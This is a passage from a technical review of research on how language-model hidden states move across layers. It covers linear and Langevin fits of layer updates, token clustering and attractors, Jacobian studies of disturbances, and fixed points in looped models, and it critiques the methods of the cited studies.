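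Linear maps between layers remain useful for analysis. *ReSAE* (2026), for instance, uses affine maps to predict a later state from an earlier one, then subtracts the prediction and analyses only the remainder.

In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) fits a separate map around each token, using the tokens with the most similar states, to predict the next layer's state from the current one. Yoo then replaces the real next state with the prediction. The model's output changes more where the prediction is worse, with average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.91 in seven models. Yoo concludes that the important computation is concentrated in the part that the maps miss. But larger errors in a state generally change the output more than smaller ones, whatever their origin, so random errors might well produce a similar correlation.

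### A bundle of paths in GPT-2 medium

Sarfati and colleagues tried to describe whole paths with one equation. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into several thousand chunks of 50 tokens and ran each through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. They recorded only the last token's state after each layer, since the model computes its next-token prediction from that state. The chunks cover different subjects and often stop mid-sentence, but their paths cluster tightly around a common route.

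About 256 directions at each layer are enough to recover most of the model's predictions. When Sarfati and colleagues discarded the rest, the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from the original predictions was about 10% of its value for unrelated texts. The 256 directions turn slightly from layer to layer, so the model could not simply drop the other 768.

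Their equation for a state k layers ahead is

x(t+k) = U(t+k) · S · U(t)ᵀ · x(t) + w.

The columns of U(t) are the singular vectors of all the chunks' states at layer t, and S is a diagonal matrix of ratios between the later and the earlier singular values. Read from right to left, the equation computes a state's coordinates along the main directions of the cloud of states, scales each coordinate by as much as the cloud stretches in that direction, and uses the results as coordinates along the cloud's main directions at the later layer. The cloud therefore rotates and stretches as a whole. The last term, w, is the difference between the actual state and this prediction. Sarfati and colleagues found that w was close to Gaussian, with zero mean and a variance of about 0.64·exp(0.18·(t+k)) in each coordinate. They also derived a continuous version of the equation, which gives positions between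 layers.

A linear classifier trained to distinguish real states from extrapolated ones was right in 46% to 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the equation predicted chunk B's real state for chunk A, and A's for B, both predictions would be wrong, but the set of extrapolated states would be identical to the set of real ones, so no classifier could separate them. The equation makes a match between the two sets almost inevitable, because it takes the later cloud's directions and spreads from the real states. For the chunks used to compute those directions and spreads, the extrapolated states have exactly the same average products of coordinates as the real ones. The average positions also nearly agree, because the first singular vector of a tight bundle lies close to its average direction, so a linear classifier has little left to tell the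 two sets apart.

The prediction errors also cast doubt on the idea that each layer adds fresh noise to a predictable movement. If it did, predicting layer 20 from layer 12 should be much less accurate than predicting it from layer 19. Sarfati and colleagues found that the error variance depends only on the target layer, so starting from a closer layer does not help. The continuous version of their model does let noise accumulate with depth, but over a single layer it produces only about a sixth of the variance they measured.

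The cloud's many minor directions are a likely cause. Where singular values are nearly equal, a small change can mix the singular vectors or swap their order, and the equation then moves a chunk's coordinate to an unrelated direction. Sarfati and colleagues show that the first four directions turn only slightly, but the cloud has hundreds of directions. The matrices of Yom Din and colleagues avoid this problem because they are fitted by least squares to each token's paired earlier and later states. The equation therefore describes well how the cloud moves, turns and spreads, but it may not reliably predict where a particular token goes.

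Chunks of random tokens also followed a common route, so the bundle does not depend on meaningful text. This route was close to the first one, though a linear classifier could separate the two bundles at every layer. In a network with random weights, the states moved along almost parallel lines in the plot, and the errors were not Gaussian and did not grow exponentially. When Sarfati and colleagues randomised only the weights of layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped at layer 12 and spread a little around that point. They conclude that training gives the network a specific kind of transport. But the state vectors are already long by layer 12, and newly initialised layers probably add only short vectors to them, so these layers would hardly move a state even if their steps were well organised.

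Llama 2 7B behaved like GPT-2. In Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, the equation worked until the last layer, where the errors were far larger than expected. The first few layers deviated from the equation in all the models. Sarfati and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning changes the outermost layers most.

### An equation of motion for average paths

Quemy designed a study for a harder test, which is whether a rule learned from some tokens predicts the steps of others. Each path belongs to a word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The path of "dog", for example, is the average, at each layer, of the model's states at all positions where the next token is "dog". It starts at the average embedding of the tokens immediately before "dog" and ends at the average state from which the model predicts "dog". Quemy averaged because the path of any single occurrence is probably unique, which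 leaves nothing to do statistics on. The study used 25,000 Wikipedia articles, cut to 128 tokens each, and obtained 25,268 paths through the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. Quemy repeated the main tests on Pythia-410M.

The equation is a Langevin model, which physicists use for particles that a force pushes while random collisions jolt them:

z(l+1) = z(l) + a(z(l)) + noise, with covariance D(z(l)).

The drift a is the part of the step that can be predicted from the current position, and the diffusion D is the spread of the rest. Both may vary from layer to layer, but they are the same functions for every token, so a token affects the step only through its current position. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) fits the same type of equation to language models, but its time steps are sentences of generated text rather than layers.

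For most tests, z holds only the first 16 principal components of the state. They retain 83% of the variance when all layers count equally, though only 12% at the embedding and 52% at the output. Quemy estimated the drift in three ways:

- an affine map;
- a quadratic map, which also uses the products of pairs of coordinates;
- a local estimate, the average step of the 64 training tokens nearest to the current position.

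Quemy tested how well the affine map, the quadratic map and the local estimate predicted the steps of a held-out fifth of the tokens. In the median layer of Pythia-160M, the affine map explained 69% of the variance and the quadratic map explained 83%. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 76% and 83%. The quadratic map was better than the affine map at every layer of both models. The local estimate also beat the affine map in 11 of 12 layers, but in only one layer with 64 components, because it needs close neighbours and these become rare in more dimensions.

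These scores measure how well the steps themselves are predicted on new tokens, counting only the variation that the average step doesn't explain. They therefore meet the standard set out earlier for the claim that the next step is predictable from the current state. However, the predictions use a separate rule for each layer, and the imagined network whose layers perform unrelated tasks would also meet the standard this way. An untrained network might too, since its MLP blocks compute their outputs from the token's own state. Quemy's figures come only from trained models, so they can't rule this out.

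Quemy also reports the share of movement common to all tokens, as defined earlier. In the median layer, the average step accounts for 76% of the steps' mean squared length. Averaging over contexts inflates this figure because it cancels much of what is specific to each occurrence of a token.

### Where the curvature comes from

Most of the nonlinearity suggested by the quadratic map's success comes from discarding coordinates. Suppose a state has two coordinates, x and y, and a layer adds y to x, which is a linear operation. If y happens to equal x² for every token, someone who keeps only x will see it change to x + x² and conclude that the layer is nonlinear.

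This is why Quemy built the surrogate described earlier, an artificial flow affine in all 768 dimensions. In 16 components, the quadratic map still beat the affine one at every layer, and its advantage was 88% as large as on the real flow. The advantage disappeared when Quemy replaced the real cloud of states with a Gaussian one of the same mean and covariance. The curvature therefore comes mostly from the shape of the cloud.

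Quemy then tested whether a neural network could capture what an affine map misses, with and without the reduction to 16 components. The table gives the gain in explained variance for the artificial and real flows. The estimated nonlinear share is the difference between these gains, corrected for how much of a deliberately added nonlinear term the network could detect.

| States | Dimensions | Affine map explains | Gain, artificial flow | Gain, real flow | Nonlinear share (median) |
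|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 16 | 0.49–0.91 | 0.04–0.30 | 0.04–0.33 | 2.1% |
| Averages | 768 | 0.58–0.91 | about 0 | 0.01–0.03 | 3.4% |
| Single occurrences | 16 | 0.20–0.86 | 0.05–0.34 | 0.06–0.59 | 19.9% |
| Single occurrences | 768 | 0.45–0.92 | about 0 | 0.02–0.15 | 16.7% |

In all 768 dimensions, the steps along the average paths are almost affine, but those between the states of single occurrences, which the model computes with, are not. A study that used only averages would have missed most of the nonlinearity.

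In the least predictable layer, an affine map of a single state explained 45% of the variance in its step. The neural network never added more than 15 percentage points, so at least 40% of the variance in that layer remained unexplained. Some of this must come from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) therefore treats the attention output as an outside influence on the token's path. Given that output, the token's current state determines its next state exactly, because the MLP block uses no other input.

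Quemy does not know whether attention or the MLP blocks produce the nonlinear part. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) partly answers this for the same model, Pythia-160M, by fitting the best affine map from each MLP block's input to its output. The map explained between 45% and 99% of the output's variance on new text, so some of the blocks are strongly nonlinear. GPT-2 has the same width and number of layers, but its range was 22% to 99.6%, and its nonlinear blocks were in different places. Its third block was almost perfectly linear, and its ninth was the least linear. Layers of the same design can thus learn to change the state in quite different ways, which is evidence against any single rule for how the state changes across depth.

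Whipp also found that the fitting method affects the result. After 3,000 steps of gradient descent, a linear map for GPT-2's second MLP block explained about 25% of the variance, whereas the exact least-squares solution explained 95%. Gradient descent was very slow because a few coordinates had extreme values. A researcher who compares a nonlinear rule with a badly fitted linear one can therefore overestimate how nonlinear the block is.

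### Do layers push tokens towards crowded regions?

A drift can be predictable without having any simple purpose. One attractive idea is that each layer moves states towards regions where many other states already lie, so that tokens gather in clusters as they pass through the network. In the Langevin model this would mean

a(z) = D(z) · ∇log p(z),

where p is the density of tokens and the gradient ∇log p points in the direction in which it rises fastest.

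Quemy estimated this direction from each token's 48 nearest neighbours and compared it with the token's actual step. The cosine between the two was on average 0.008 lower than with the swapped pairings described earlier. Across layers, it ranged from 0.116 lower to 0.053 higher. The same method gave a difference of about 0.90 for an artificial process built to follow the density.

The equation also implies that the dot product of the drift and the gradient is positive at every point if the diffusion matrix D is positive definite, as it must be when there is noise in every direction. In Quemy's artificial processes, the dot product was positive for practically all tokens. In Pythia, it was positive for 48% of tokens, and for 49% when the gradients were swapped between tokens. Removing the average step, which could have hidden a weaker tendency, did not change the result.

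So the average paths don't climb towards crowded regions, though they may still descend some other landscape. Drift that circulates can't descend any landscape, because a point going round a loop returns to its starting height, which is impossible if it always moves downhill.

Quemy fitted the best cubic polynomial landscape and compared it with a quadratic drift that did not have to follow a landscape. Depending on the layer, the landscape explained 55% to 96% as much variance as the drift. The remaining 4% to 45% is the rotational share, which comes mainly from the linear part of the layers, since the artificial affine flow had nearly the same range.

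The upper figure is probably too high, because an artificial flow with no rotation in the full 768 dimensions still showed a rotational share of up to 23% after reduction to 16 dimensions. The figures also depend on how strongly the fit penalises large coefficients. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger raised the last layer's rotational share from 4% to 19%, but did not change the ranking of the layers.

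### Noise that remembers the token

The most informative result in Quemy's study is a failed simulation. If the Langevin model describes how hidden states move from layer to layer, it should generate complete paths. Quemy started each held-out token from its actual embedding and applied the fitted equation 12 times, adding the predicted drift and a new random draw each time.

The simulated tokens stayed too close together. In the middle of the network, their spread was 0.53 times that of the real tokens. This ratio rose to 0.87 by the last layer, then fell to about a quarter after the model's final normalisation. The same procedure doubled the spread of a control process whose spread should have stayed constant, so the method's local averaging did not cause the low spread.

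Quemy then replaced the independent noise draws for each simulated token with the prediction errors of one real token, in their original order. The drift and the overall size of the noise stayed the same. The simulated spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real spread at every layer before the final normalisation, compared with 0.45 to 0.91 times for independent draws. The final step still halved the spread.

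The reason is that errors which point the same way add up, whereas independent ones largely cancel. Suppose the drift misses each step by c + e, where c is fixed for each token and e is new at every layer. After L layers, the variance of the accumulated errors is

L² · var(c) + L · var(e).

If a simulation draws the whole error afresh at each layer, the variance is only L · (var(c) + var(e)). When c and e each have a variance of one half, the real variance after six layers is 21 and the simulated variance is 6, so the simulated spread is √(6/21), or 0.53, of the real one. This matches Quemy's figure by coincidence, since the example ignores both the drift and the initial spread, but it shows that moderate persistence is enough to produce a shortfall of this size.

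Much of what had looked like noise is therefore a lasting difference between tokens. Quemy calls this difference token identity, and other measurements in the study make that plausible. Tokens near the average direction of the cloud at the start tend to be near it at the end, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Tokens in crowded regions tend to stay in them. But a token's rank by length is slightly reversed in Pythia-160M (−0.17), though fairly well preserved in Pythia-410M (0.47).

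Token identity may not explain all of this persistence, though. The model includes 16 coordinates and omits 752. If the omitted coordinates also change slowly, they could push the included ones in the same direction layer after layer, and a model with all of them would need less noise. Rare tokens are another source of persistence. Each token's average uses the same occurrences at every layer, so a few unrepresentative contexts would shift its whole path. Quemy estimates the resulting error at 40% of the typical distance between tokens for tokens with five occurrences, and at 2% for those with more than a thousand. Repeating the simulation with only frequent tokens would show how much this error contributes.

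Whichever explanation is right, the errors are not independent, so a random walk around a predictable drift does not describe these paths. A token's current position in the 16 coordinates predicts its next step better when combined with its earlier deviations from the drift than it does alone.

### One linear map for every layer

All of these rules change from layer to layer. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) tested a single matrix at every layer. If that worked, the matrix would be much closer to a law of motion.

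Koopman theory treats nonlinear processes as linear ones by tracking more quantities. For example, a rule that replaces x with x/2 and y with y + x² is nonlinear in x and y. If one also tracks x², which becomes x²/4, each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones. The Koopman operator is the linear rule one gets by tracking all possible functions of the state. Kayal and Dashti used the simplest approximation, which tracks only the coordinates themselves. They fitted one matrix, limited to 100 directions, by least squares to all pairs of successive states.

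Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers and 2,048 dimensions. The texts were 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For each subject, they fitted a single matrix to 3,600 transitions from all depths. On average, the predicted next state differed from the real one by 18.4% of the real state's length, apparently on the same transitions they had used for fitting.

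Kayal and Dashti compared the matrix with the identity map, which assumes no movement, on five subjects to see how much of this accuracy comes from the similarity of neighbouring states. The error was 19.0% for the matrix and 24.5% for the identity map. Squaring these errors shows that the matrix accounts for roughly 40% of the steps' squared length, a modest improvement. In Quemy's data, a constant vector for each layer accounted for 76%, though that figure is for averaged paths in another model. Kayal and Dashti did not test such a baseline, so one matrix for all layers may do worse than a rule that ignores the state.

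They describe the network as nearly linear in its interior and strongly nonlinear at both ends. The explained variance was about 0.99 from layer 3 to layer 33, −0.04 for the first layer and 0.73 for the last. Their measure scores predictions of the whole next state rather than the step from one layer to the next, and it does not subtract the average state. Predicting no change would therefore score 0.97 for the 31st step of a random walk that starts at the origin. The low value for the first layer needn't mean that the layer is nonlinear. Least squares gives most weight to the largest errors, and states usually grow with depth, so a single matrix shared across layers will fit the large late states at the expense of the small early ones. Quemy fitted a separate affine map to the first layer of Pythia-160M, and that map explained 73% of the variance in the steps.

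The poor fit that Kayal and Dashti found at the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B resembles the failures that Sarfati and colleagues found in Mistral and Llama 3.2. Sarfati and colleagues suspected fine-tuning as the cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-3B is a base model, meaning one that hasn't been fine-tuned.

Kayal and Dashti also tried a nonlinear map based on kernels, which compare each state with all the others. Its error ranged from 64% to more than 1,000%, while the identity map, which predicts no change, has an error of only 24.5%. They cite the nonlinear map's poor results as evidence that a linear map is sufficient, but a method that does so much worse than predicting no change has failed as an estimator, so its results are not evidence of whether the layers are linear.

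The matrices were characteristic of their subjects. Kayal and Dashti took the 50 most important eigenvectors of each matrix, which they call modes, and used the subspace spanned by these modes as a fingerprint. They split each subject's questions into halves and fitted a matrix to each half. In 97% of cases, the closest match to a fingerprint from one half was the same subject's fingerprint from the other half, compared with 2% by chance. For 72% of subjects, the nearest other subject belonged to the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. Six other models from the Qwen and Llama families gave similar results.

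Kayal and Dashti take this as evidence that the model processes related subjects in similar ways. But they acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with static summaries, such as a subject's average state or the principal directions of its states, which might identify subjects equally well. This is likely, because the share of subjects with a neighbour from the same category was again 72% when they used all 100 modes instead of 50. With all 100, the fingerprint contains every direction the matrix can produce, so it no longer depends on the individual modes or on how the matrix stretches them. Since neighbouring states are so similar, these directions must be close to the principal directions of the states, which can be found without knowing the order of the layers.

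## Whether disturbed states return to their path

Researchers fit rules for how hidden states change across layers to undisturbed states, so even a good rule may fail for a state pushed off its path. The claim that a disturbed state returns to its path therefore needs a separate test, which tracks its distance from the undisturbed version across layers. Papers that make this claim often use the term "attractor", which fits some networks better than others.

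### What an attractor requires

An attractor is defined for a single map applied repeatedly. For example, the map that replaces a number x with 0.5x + 1 takes 10 to 6, then to 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2. The number 2 is a fixed point, meaning that the map leaves it unchanged, and it is an attractor because nearby numbers also converge to it.

An ordinary transformer has no attractors in this strict sense, because each layer acts only once per token, and layer 11 will generally move a point that layer 10 leaves unchanged.

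Disturbances can still shrink when the path has no fixed point to settle at. For example, if layer l replaces x with 0.5x + c(l), and c(l) is different at every layer, no state stays fixed across all layers, but the distance between two versions of a state halves at each one. A return to the path requires only that this distance shrinks. If each layer shrinks a disturbance by 10%, 3% of it remains after 32 layers but 73% remains after three, so a disturbance close to the output will look uncorrected whether or not the layers shrink it.

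Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, which carries any disturbance forward at full size. The disturbance shrinks only if it changes the layer's output in a way that counteracts it, so any return to the original path has to come from the layers' weights.

### Tokens that attract one another

The main theoretical work on attractors in transformers is about the tokens of one text drawing closer to each other. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles that move over the surface of a sphere, with depth as time. Token i moves according to

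dx_i/dt = P_i(A_i1·x_1 + ... + A_in·x_n),

A_ij = exp(β x_i·x_j) / (sum of exp(β x_i·x_k) over all k).

The A_ij are attention weights, and β controls how much they concentrate on tokens similar to x_i. P_i removes the component of the sum along x_i, which keeps the token on the sphere and models the effect of normalisation.

The model is much simpler than a transformer. It has one attention head and no MLP blocks, every token attends to every other, and the query, key and value matrices equal the identity at every depth. Because the same rule applies at every depth, "attractor" has its strict meaning here.

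In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at one point, whatever β is. This is easiest to see when the tokens all start in one half of the sphere, as random tokens almost surely do if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Some direction w then has a positive dot product with every token. Attention can only pull the token least aligned with w towards tokens that are at least as well aligned, so the smallest dot product never falls, and the tokens converge. This argument works for any query and key matrices as long as the value matrix is the identity.

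The theorem is about infinite depth, which makes the speed important. For n tokens that start perpendicular to one another, Geshkovski and colleagues derive an equation for the cosine γ that every pair then shares:

dγ/dt = 2e^(βγ) · (1 − γ) · ((n − 1)γ + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βγ)).

One layer corresponds to about one unit of time. For 32 tokens, the equation gives a cosine of 0.5 after 1.7 units if β = 0, but after about 175 units if β = 9. With attention as sharp as β = 9, a real network would run out of layers long before its tokens converged. In simulations with large β, the tokens first gathered in several clusters that lasted a long time before merging. Geshkovski and colleagues couldn't explain these clusters theoretically and list them as an open problem.

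They also simulated tokens with random query, key and value matrices instead of identity matrices. The tokens still clustered, though there is no proof for that case. To test trained weights, they ran one paragraph from Wikipedia through ALBERT XLarge v2, a 24-layer model that uses the same weights at every layer. The cosines between the paragraph's tokens moved towards 1 with depth, and moved closer still when they ran the model for 48 layers. This is weak evidence that tokens cluster in models whose layers have different weights. In the eight trained models of *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, tokens of the same document were still nearly perpendicular late in the network, once the other documents' average was subtracted.

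Even with constant weights, where the tokens go depends on the value matrix. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) leaves out normalisation and in most cases rescales the tokens to keep them from diverging. If the value matrix is the identity, the tokens approach the boundary of a polytope, usually its corners. If it has a single, positive leading eigenvalue, they approach at most three parallel hyperplanes (under a mild condition on the queries and keys). If it is minus the identity, they all converge to the origin. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) describes a large continuous family of clustered fixed points in the limit where the numbers of tokens and dimensions grow together.

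However, tokens can cluster without returning to their original path. In the model with identity matrices, the motion depends only on the tokens' positions relative to one another. Rotating all the starting tokens by 5° therefore rotates every later position by 5°, and the tokens meet at a different point. Clustering reduces the distances between tokens but never undoes a shift they all share. Similarly, if a disturbance moves the tokens from one fixed point to a neighbouring one in a continuous family, they stay there.

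### Turning and returning in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts measured the speed of the last token's state, meaning the length of its steps, in a trained model with 32 different layers. The speed was fairly constant in the early layers and rose later, most steeply in the last third of the network. The MLP blocks moved the state further than the attention blocks did. A state settling towards a fixed point would take shorter and shorter steps, so the rising speed is evidence against settling, even though neighbouring states became more similar.

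Their claim that single coordinates trace periodic orbits rests on an average of 10.74 turns per coordinate, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. A random walk would make about 11 turns, as calculated earlier, so the result that needs explaining is the near-zero count for shuffled layers. Any fluctuating series tends to circulate clockwise when plotted against its rate of change, including a shuffled series if one recalculates its rate of change after shuffling. A series of 64 independent, normally distributed values makes about a quarter turn per step, or about 15 turns in all.

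An average near zero is what one would expect if they shuffled the points but left each value paired with its original rate of change. Every order of the points is then as likely as its reverse, which turns the other way, so the turns cancel on average. Fernando and Guitchounts write only that they permuted the order of the layers, but their result fits this second procedure much better. It breaks the link between a value and its rate of change, and that link is what produces the turning in the first place. A random walk keeps the link, which makes it the better control. (By their formula, clockwise turns are negative, so they presumably reversed the sign before reporting a positive average.)

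They also disturbed the states for one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane of the first two principal components of all the states, and replaced the state at a chosen layer with each grid point in turn. Replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23 led to paths closer to the undisturbed one than replacements at layers 0 and 31. They describe the dynamics as self-correcting and akin to a "pseudo-attractor".

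The experiment has several weaknesses. Each replacement state has average values on every component outside the plane, so it has lost nearly everything specific to the prompt. A path that returns to the right place in the plane could still be far from the original in the other 4,094 dimensions. Layer 31 is the last layer, so a state moved there has hardly any chance to return.

Fernando and Guitchounts write that they replaced the activations at the input to the attention layer, but it is also unclear whether they changed the residual stream itself or only the copy that enters the attention block. If they changed only the copy, the original state would have remained in the stream, and adding the block's output to it would have put the path back near its old position at once. That would be consistent with their report that states returned immediately to a point close to the original. A stronger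 test would add small random vectors to the stream itself, use many prompts and measure distances in the full space. They suggest adding noise as a next step.

### How single layers treat a disturbance

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, used Jacobians, which describe how a layer changes any small disturbance. They studied last-token states from 1,000 text samples in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B. They also had OLMo's weights from before training, which gave them an untrained version of the same network.

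The Jacobians were computed by passing each state through the layer alone, without the tokens before it. A token that can attend only to itself has an attention weight of 1 on itself, whatever its query and key. The query and key matrices therefore have no effect on these Jacobians, which leave out a large part of what attention does.

One of their measures, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions it sends them to. Its value is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated in 4,096 dimensions (0.025 in Gemma's 2,560).

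| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Fernando and Guitchounts call the early layers rotation-dominated and the late ones near-symmetric. "Rotation" is a misleading word for the early layers. A rotation preserves all lengths, whereas Llama's early layers amplify some directions about a million times as much as others. Low self-alignment means that a layer reads from some directions and writes to different ones, which need not involve turning. (Quemy's rotational share, discussed earlier, measures something else, namely drift that cannot descend a landscape.)

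The technical name for such a matrix is non-normal. A small example is

[1 10; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. It turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (10, 1), which is ten times as long, although both of its eigenvalues are 1 and would suggest no growth at all.

The near-symmetry of the late layers comes mostly from the identity matrix, which represents the part of the state that passes through unchanged. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from the Jacobian, self-alignment in Llama stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The size of the remainder relative to the full Jacobian fell with depth, from 0.96 to 0.52. Late layers therefore pass on more of a disturbance unchanged, rather than returning the state to its path.

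About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex numbers, which come in pairs and describe a combination of turning and stretching. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers pass information through rotating modes at every depth. However, a large random matrix also has mostly complex eigenvalues. A standard result is that an n × n matrix of independent, normally distributed entries has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. That is 51 for n = 4,096 (98.8% complex) and 40 for Gemma's n = 2,560 (98.4% complex). Adding the identity moves every eigenvalue by 1, so the complex ones stay complex. The observed 98% is therefore not evidence of learned rotation. The count also doesn't measure how much each mode turns. For example, an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.01i is complex but turns by only 0.6°.

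### Why a funnel is not a return

To follow a disturbance through to the last state, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers. They measured the effective rank of these products, defined as

exp(−(p(1)·ln p(1) + p(2)·ln p(2) + ...)),

where p(i) is the square of the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. In Llama the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For Gemma's 42 layers it was 5.9. The product for all of OLMo's layers had an effective rank of 326 before training and about 42 after it, so most of the narrowing is learned.

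The larger effective ranks may be too low. To save computation, the paper kept only 512 directions for the Llama matrices and for OLMo's products, so none of these values could exceed 512. The untrained product's 326 and Llama's starting value of 436 are both fairly close to that limit. For a single untrained OLMo layer, where the paper kept every direction, the effective rank was about 4,006. The paper reports that OLMo's effective rank dropped by two orders of magnitude during training, but the drop from 326 to 42 is about eightfold, though the real drop may well be larger.

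To find the source of the narrowing, they used the Schur decomposition, which puts a matrix's eigenvalues on the diagonal and its non-normal part above it. In every layer, they removed the non-normal part, doubled it, or replaced it with a random matrix of the same overall size, then multiplied the layers again. The unmodified values differ slightly from those given earlier because this was a separate calculation.

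| Model | Non-normal part removed | Unmodified | Doubled | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 216 |
| OLMo, trained | 314 | 56 | 12 | 349 |
| Gemma | 39 | 5.9 | 1.6 | – |

They conclude that the narrowing depends on the trained non-normal part and not on the eigenvalues. But the eigenvalues must contribute something, since Llama's effective rank is still only 45 without the non-normal part. Removing this part also makes the input and output directions agree and ends the uneven stretching, so the test doesn't separate these two effects. For example, the small matrix above multiplies one direction by about 10 and another by about 0.1, and deleting the 10 would remove that difference as well as aligning the directions. A random replacement doesn't separate the effects either, because it spreads its strength over many directions. Keeping the trained matrix's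 strengths and randomising only its directions could separate them.

The narrowing does not show that disturbances shrink, because effective rank measures only how evenly the total effect is spread across directions. For example, a map that multiplies one coordinate by 100 and leaves the other unchanged has an effective rank very close to 1, but it turns the disturbance (1, 1) into (100, 1). Halving both coordinates shrinks every disturbance, although the effective rank is 2. In the experiment with the Schur decomposition, restoring the non-normal part increased the size of the product by several orders of magnitude, so disturbances in the few surviving directions may grow a great deal. Different disturbances would then move the last state along nearly the same line, but away from where it would have been without them.

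Disturbed states are most likely to return in Llama's middle layers. Only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues there have a size above 1, and these layers include two of the three from which states seemed to recover best in the earlier experiment. But eigenvalues below 1 don't guarantee a return, because a non-normal matrix can still enlarge a disturbance. If both 1s in the small example were 0.9, the matrix would still turn (0, 1) into (10, 0.9).

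### Two measures of alignment

Fernando and Guitchounts also checked whether the leading output directions of one layer match the leading input directions of the next. In Llama the overlap averaged 0.016, the value for unrelated directions, and in trained OLMo it was 0.032. This seems to contradict Aubry and colleagues, who found that training couples neighbouring layers.

Aubry and colleagues compared the layers' input directions with each other and their output directions with each other, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts compared one layer's output directions with the next layer's input directions. Suppose two successive layers both read the first coordinate and add its value to the second coordinate. The layers have identical input directions and identical output directions, so they are perfectly coupled. But the first layer's output direction is perpendicular to the second layer's input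 direction, so the overlap that Fernando and Guitchounts measured would be zero. Neither layer uses the other's result. If the first coordinate is disturbed by 1, the second coordinate is off by 1 after the first layer and by 2 after the second layer.

This explanation does not fully account for the measured overlap in Llama's late layers. If neighbouring layers had the same 64 leading input directions, the overlap between one layer's outputs and the next layer's inputs would equal the self-alignment within a layer, which is about 0.56 in those layers and far above the measured value. The leading directions of the full Jacobians must therefore differ a good deal from one late layer to the next. Aubry and colleagues left out the identity, and without it the figures are easier to reconcile, because self-alignment is also low. The overlap between layers was then 0.019 in Llama and 0.060 in trained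 OLMo, with values of 0.09 to 0.15 in OLMo's layers 6 to 14. At least in OLMo, some layers do seem to respond to what the previous layer added to the hidden state.

### Looped models

Some recent language models apply the same block of layers many times, so researchers can look for fixed points directly. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four such models on 256 mathematics problems. They ran each model for 128 loops and measured how far its states were from their final positions.

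| Model | Layers in the loop | Loops in training | Input fed in again at each loop | Reaches a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No |

Any path eventually gets closer to its own last point, so the important measure is how fast it does so. After 64 steps, a 128-step random walk would still be at 71% of its original distance from that point. The three models that reached fixed points converged within far fewer loops, while Ouro kept drifting.

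If a pass through the whole looped block leaves the state unchanged, the state after each layer also returns to the same value on every pass, so each layer has its own fixed point. These fixed points can differ between layers, so the path becomes a closed cycle. This is a true periodic orbit, unlike the turning coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B. However, without a system prompt, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not settle at a fixed point, and some of them oscillated instead.

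Blayney and colleagues attribute much of the stability to feeding the input in again. For models that do not normalise the stream itself, they write the update from one loop to the next as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + N(x(t), e),

where e is the input and N stands for everything nonlinear. If N is ignored, a disturbance to x is multiplied by A at each loop and dies away when the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The state then settles at a point that depends on e, so it can lose the disturbance without losing the input. In the retrofitted Llama the spectral radius is 0.48, which would reduce a disturbance to less than a thousandth after ten loops or so. Without the repeated input, A is the identity and the linear part preserves disturbances in full. An ordinary pre-norm transformer is in the same position.

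Training isn't necessary for this kind of stability. In untrained 12-layer models, feeding the input in again led to fixed points with most placements of normalisation, and no model was stable without this repeated input. In one unstable design, the states kept getting longer, which made it look stable by cosine similarity.

Settling from one starting point does not strictly prove that neighbouring states settle there too, and the spectral radius covers only the linear part. The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment by Blayney and colleagues, who replaced A with a single number and trained small Parcae models with values from 0.25 to 1, using at most 16 loops. When they ran the models for more loops than that, the states kept growing and the predictions got worse at a value of 1, while both remained stable at 0.25.

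## Whether the path carries information that single layers lack

The full set of states after any layer determines everything the model computes afterwards, but a classifier might still learn more easily from several layers than from one. Researchers have looked for this advantage in the predictions that intermediate states imply and in classifiers that use whole paths to recognise correct answers.

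### Layers as successive improvements to a guess

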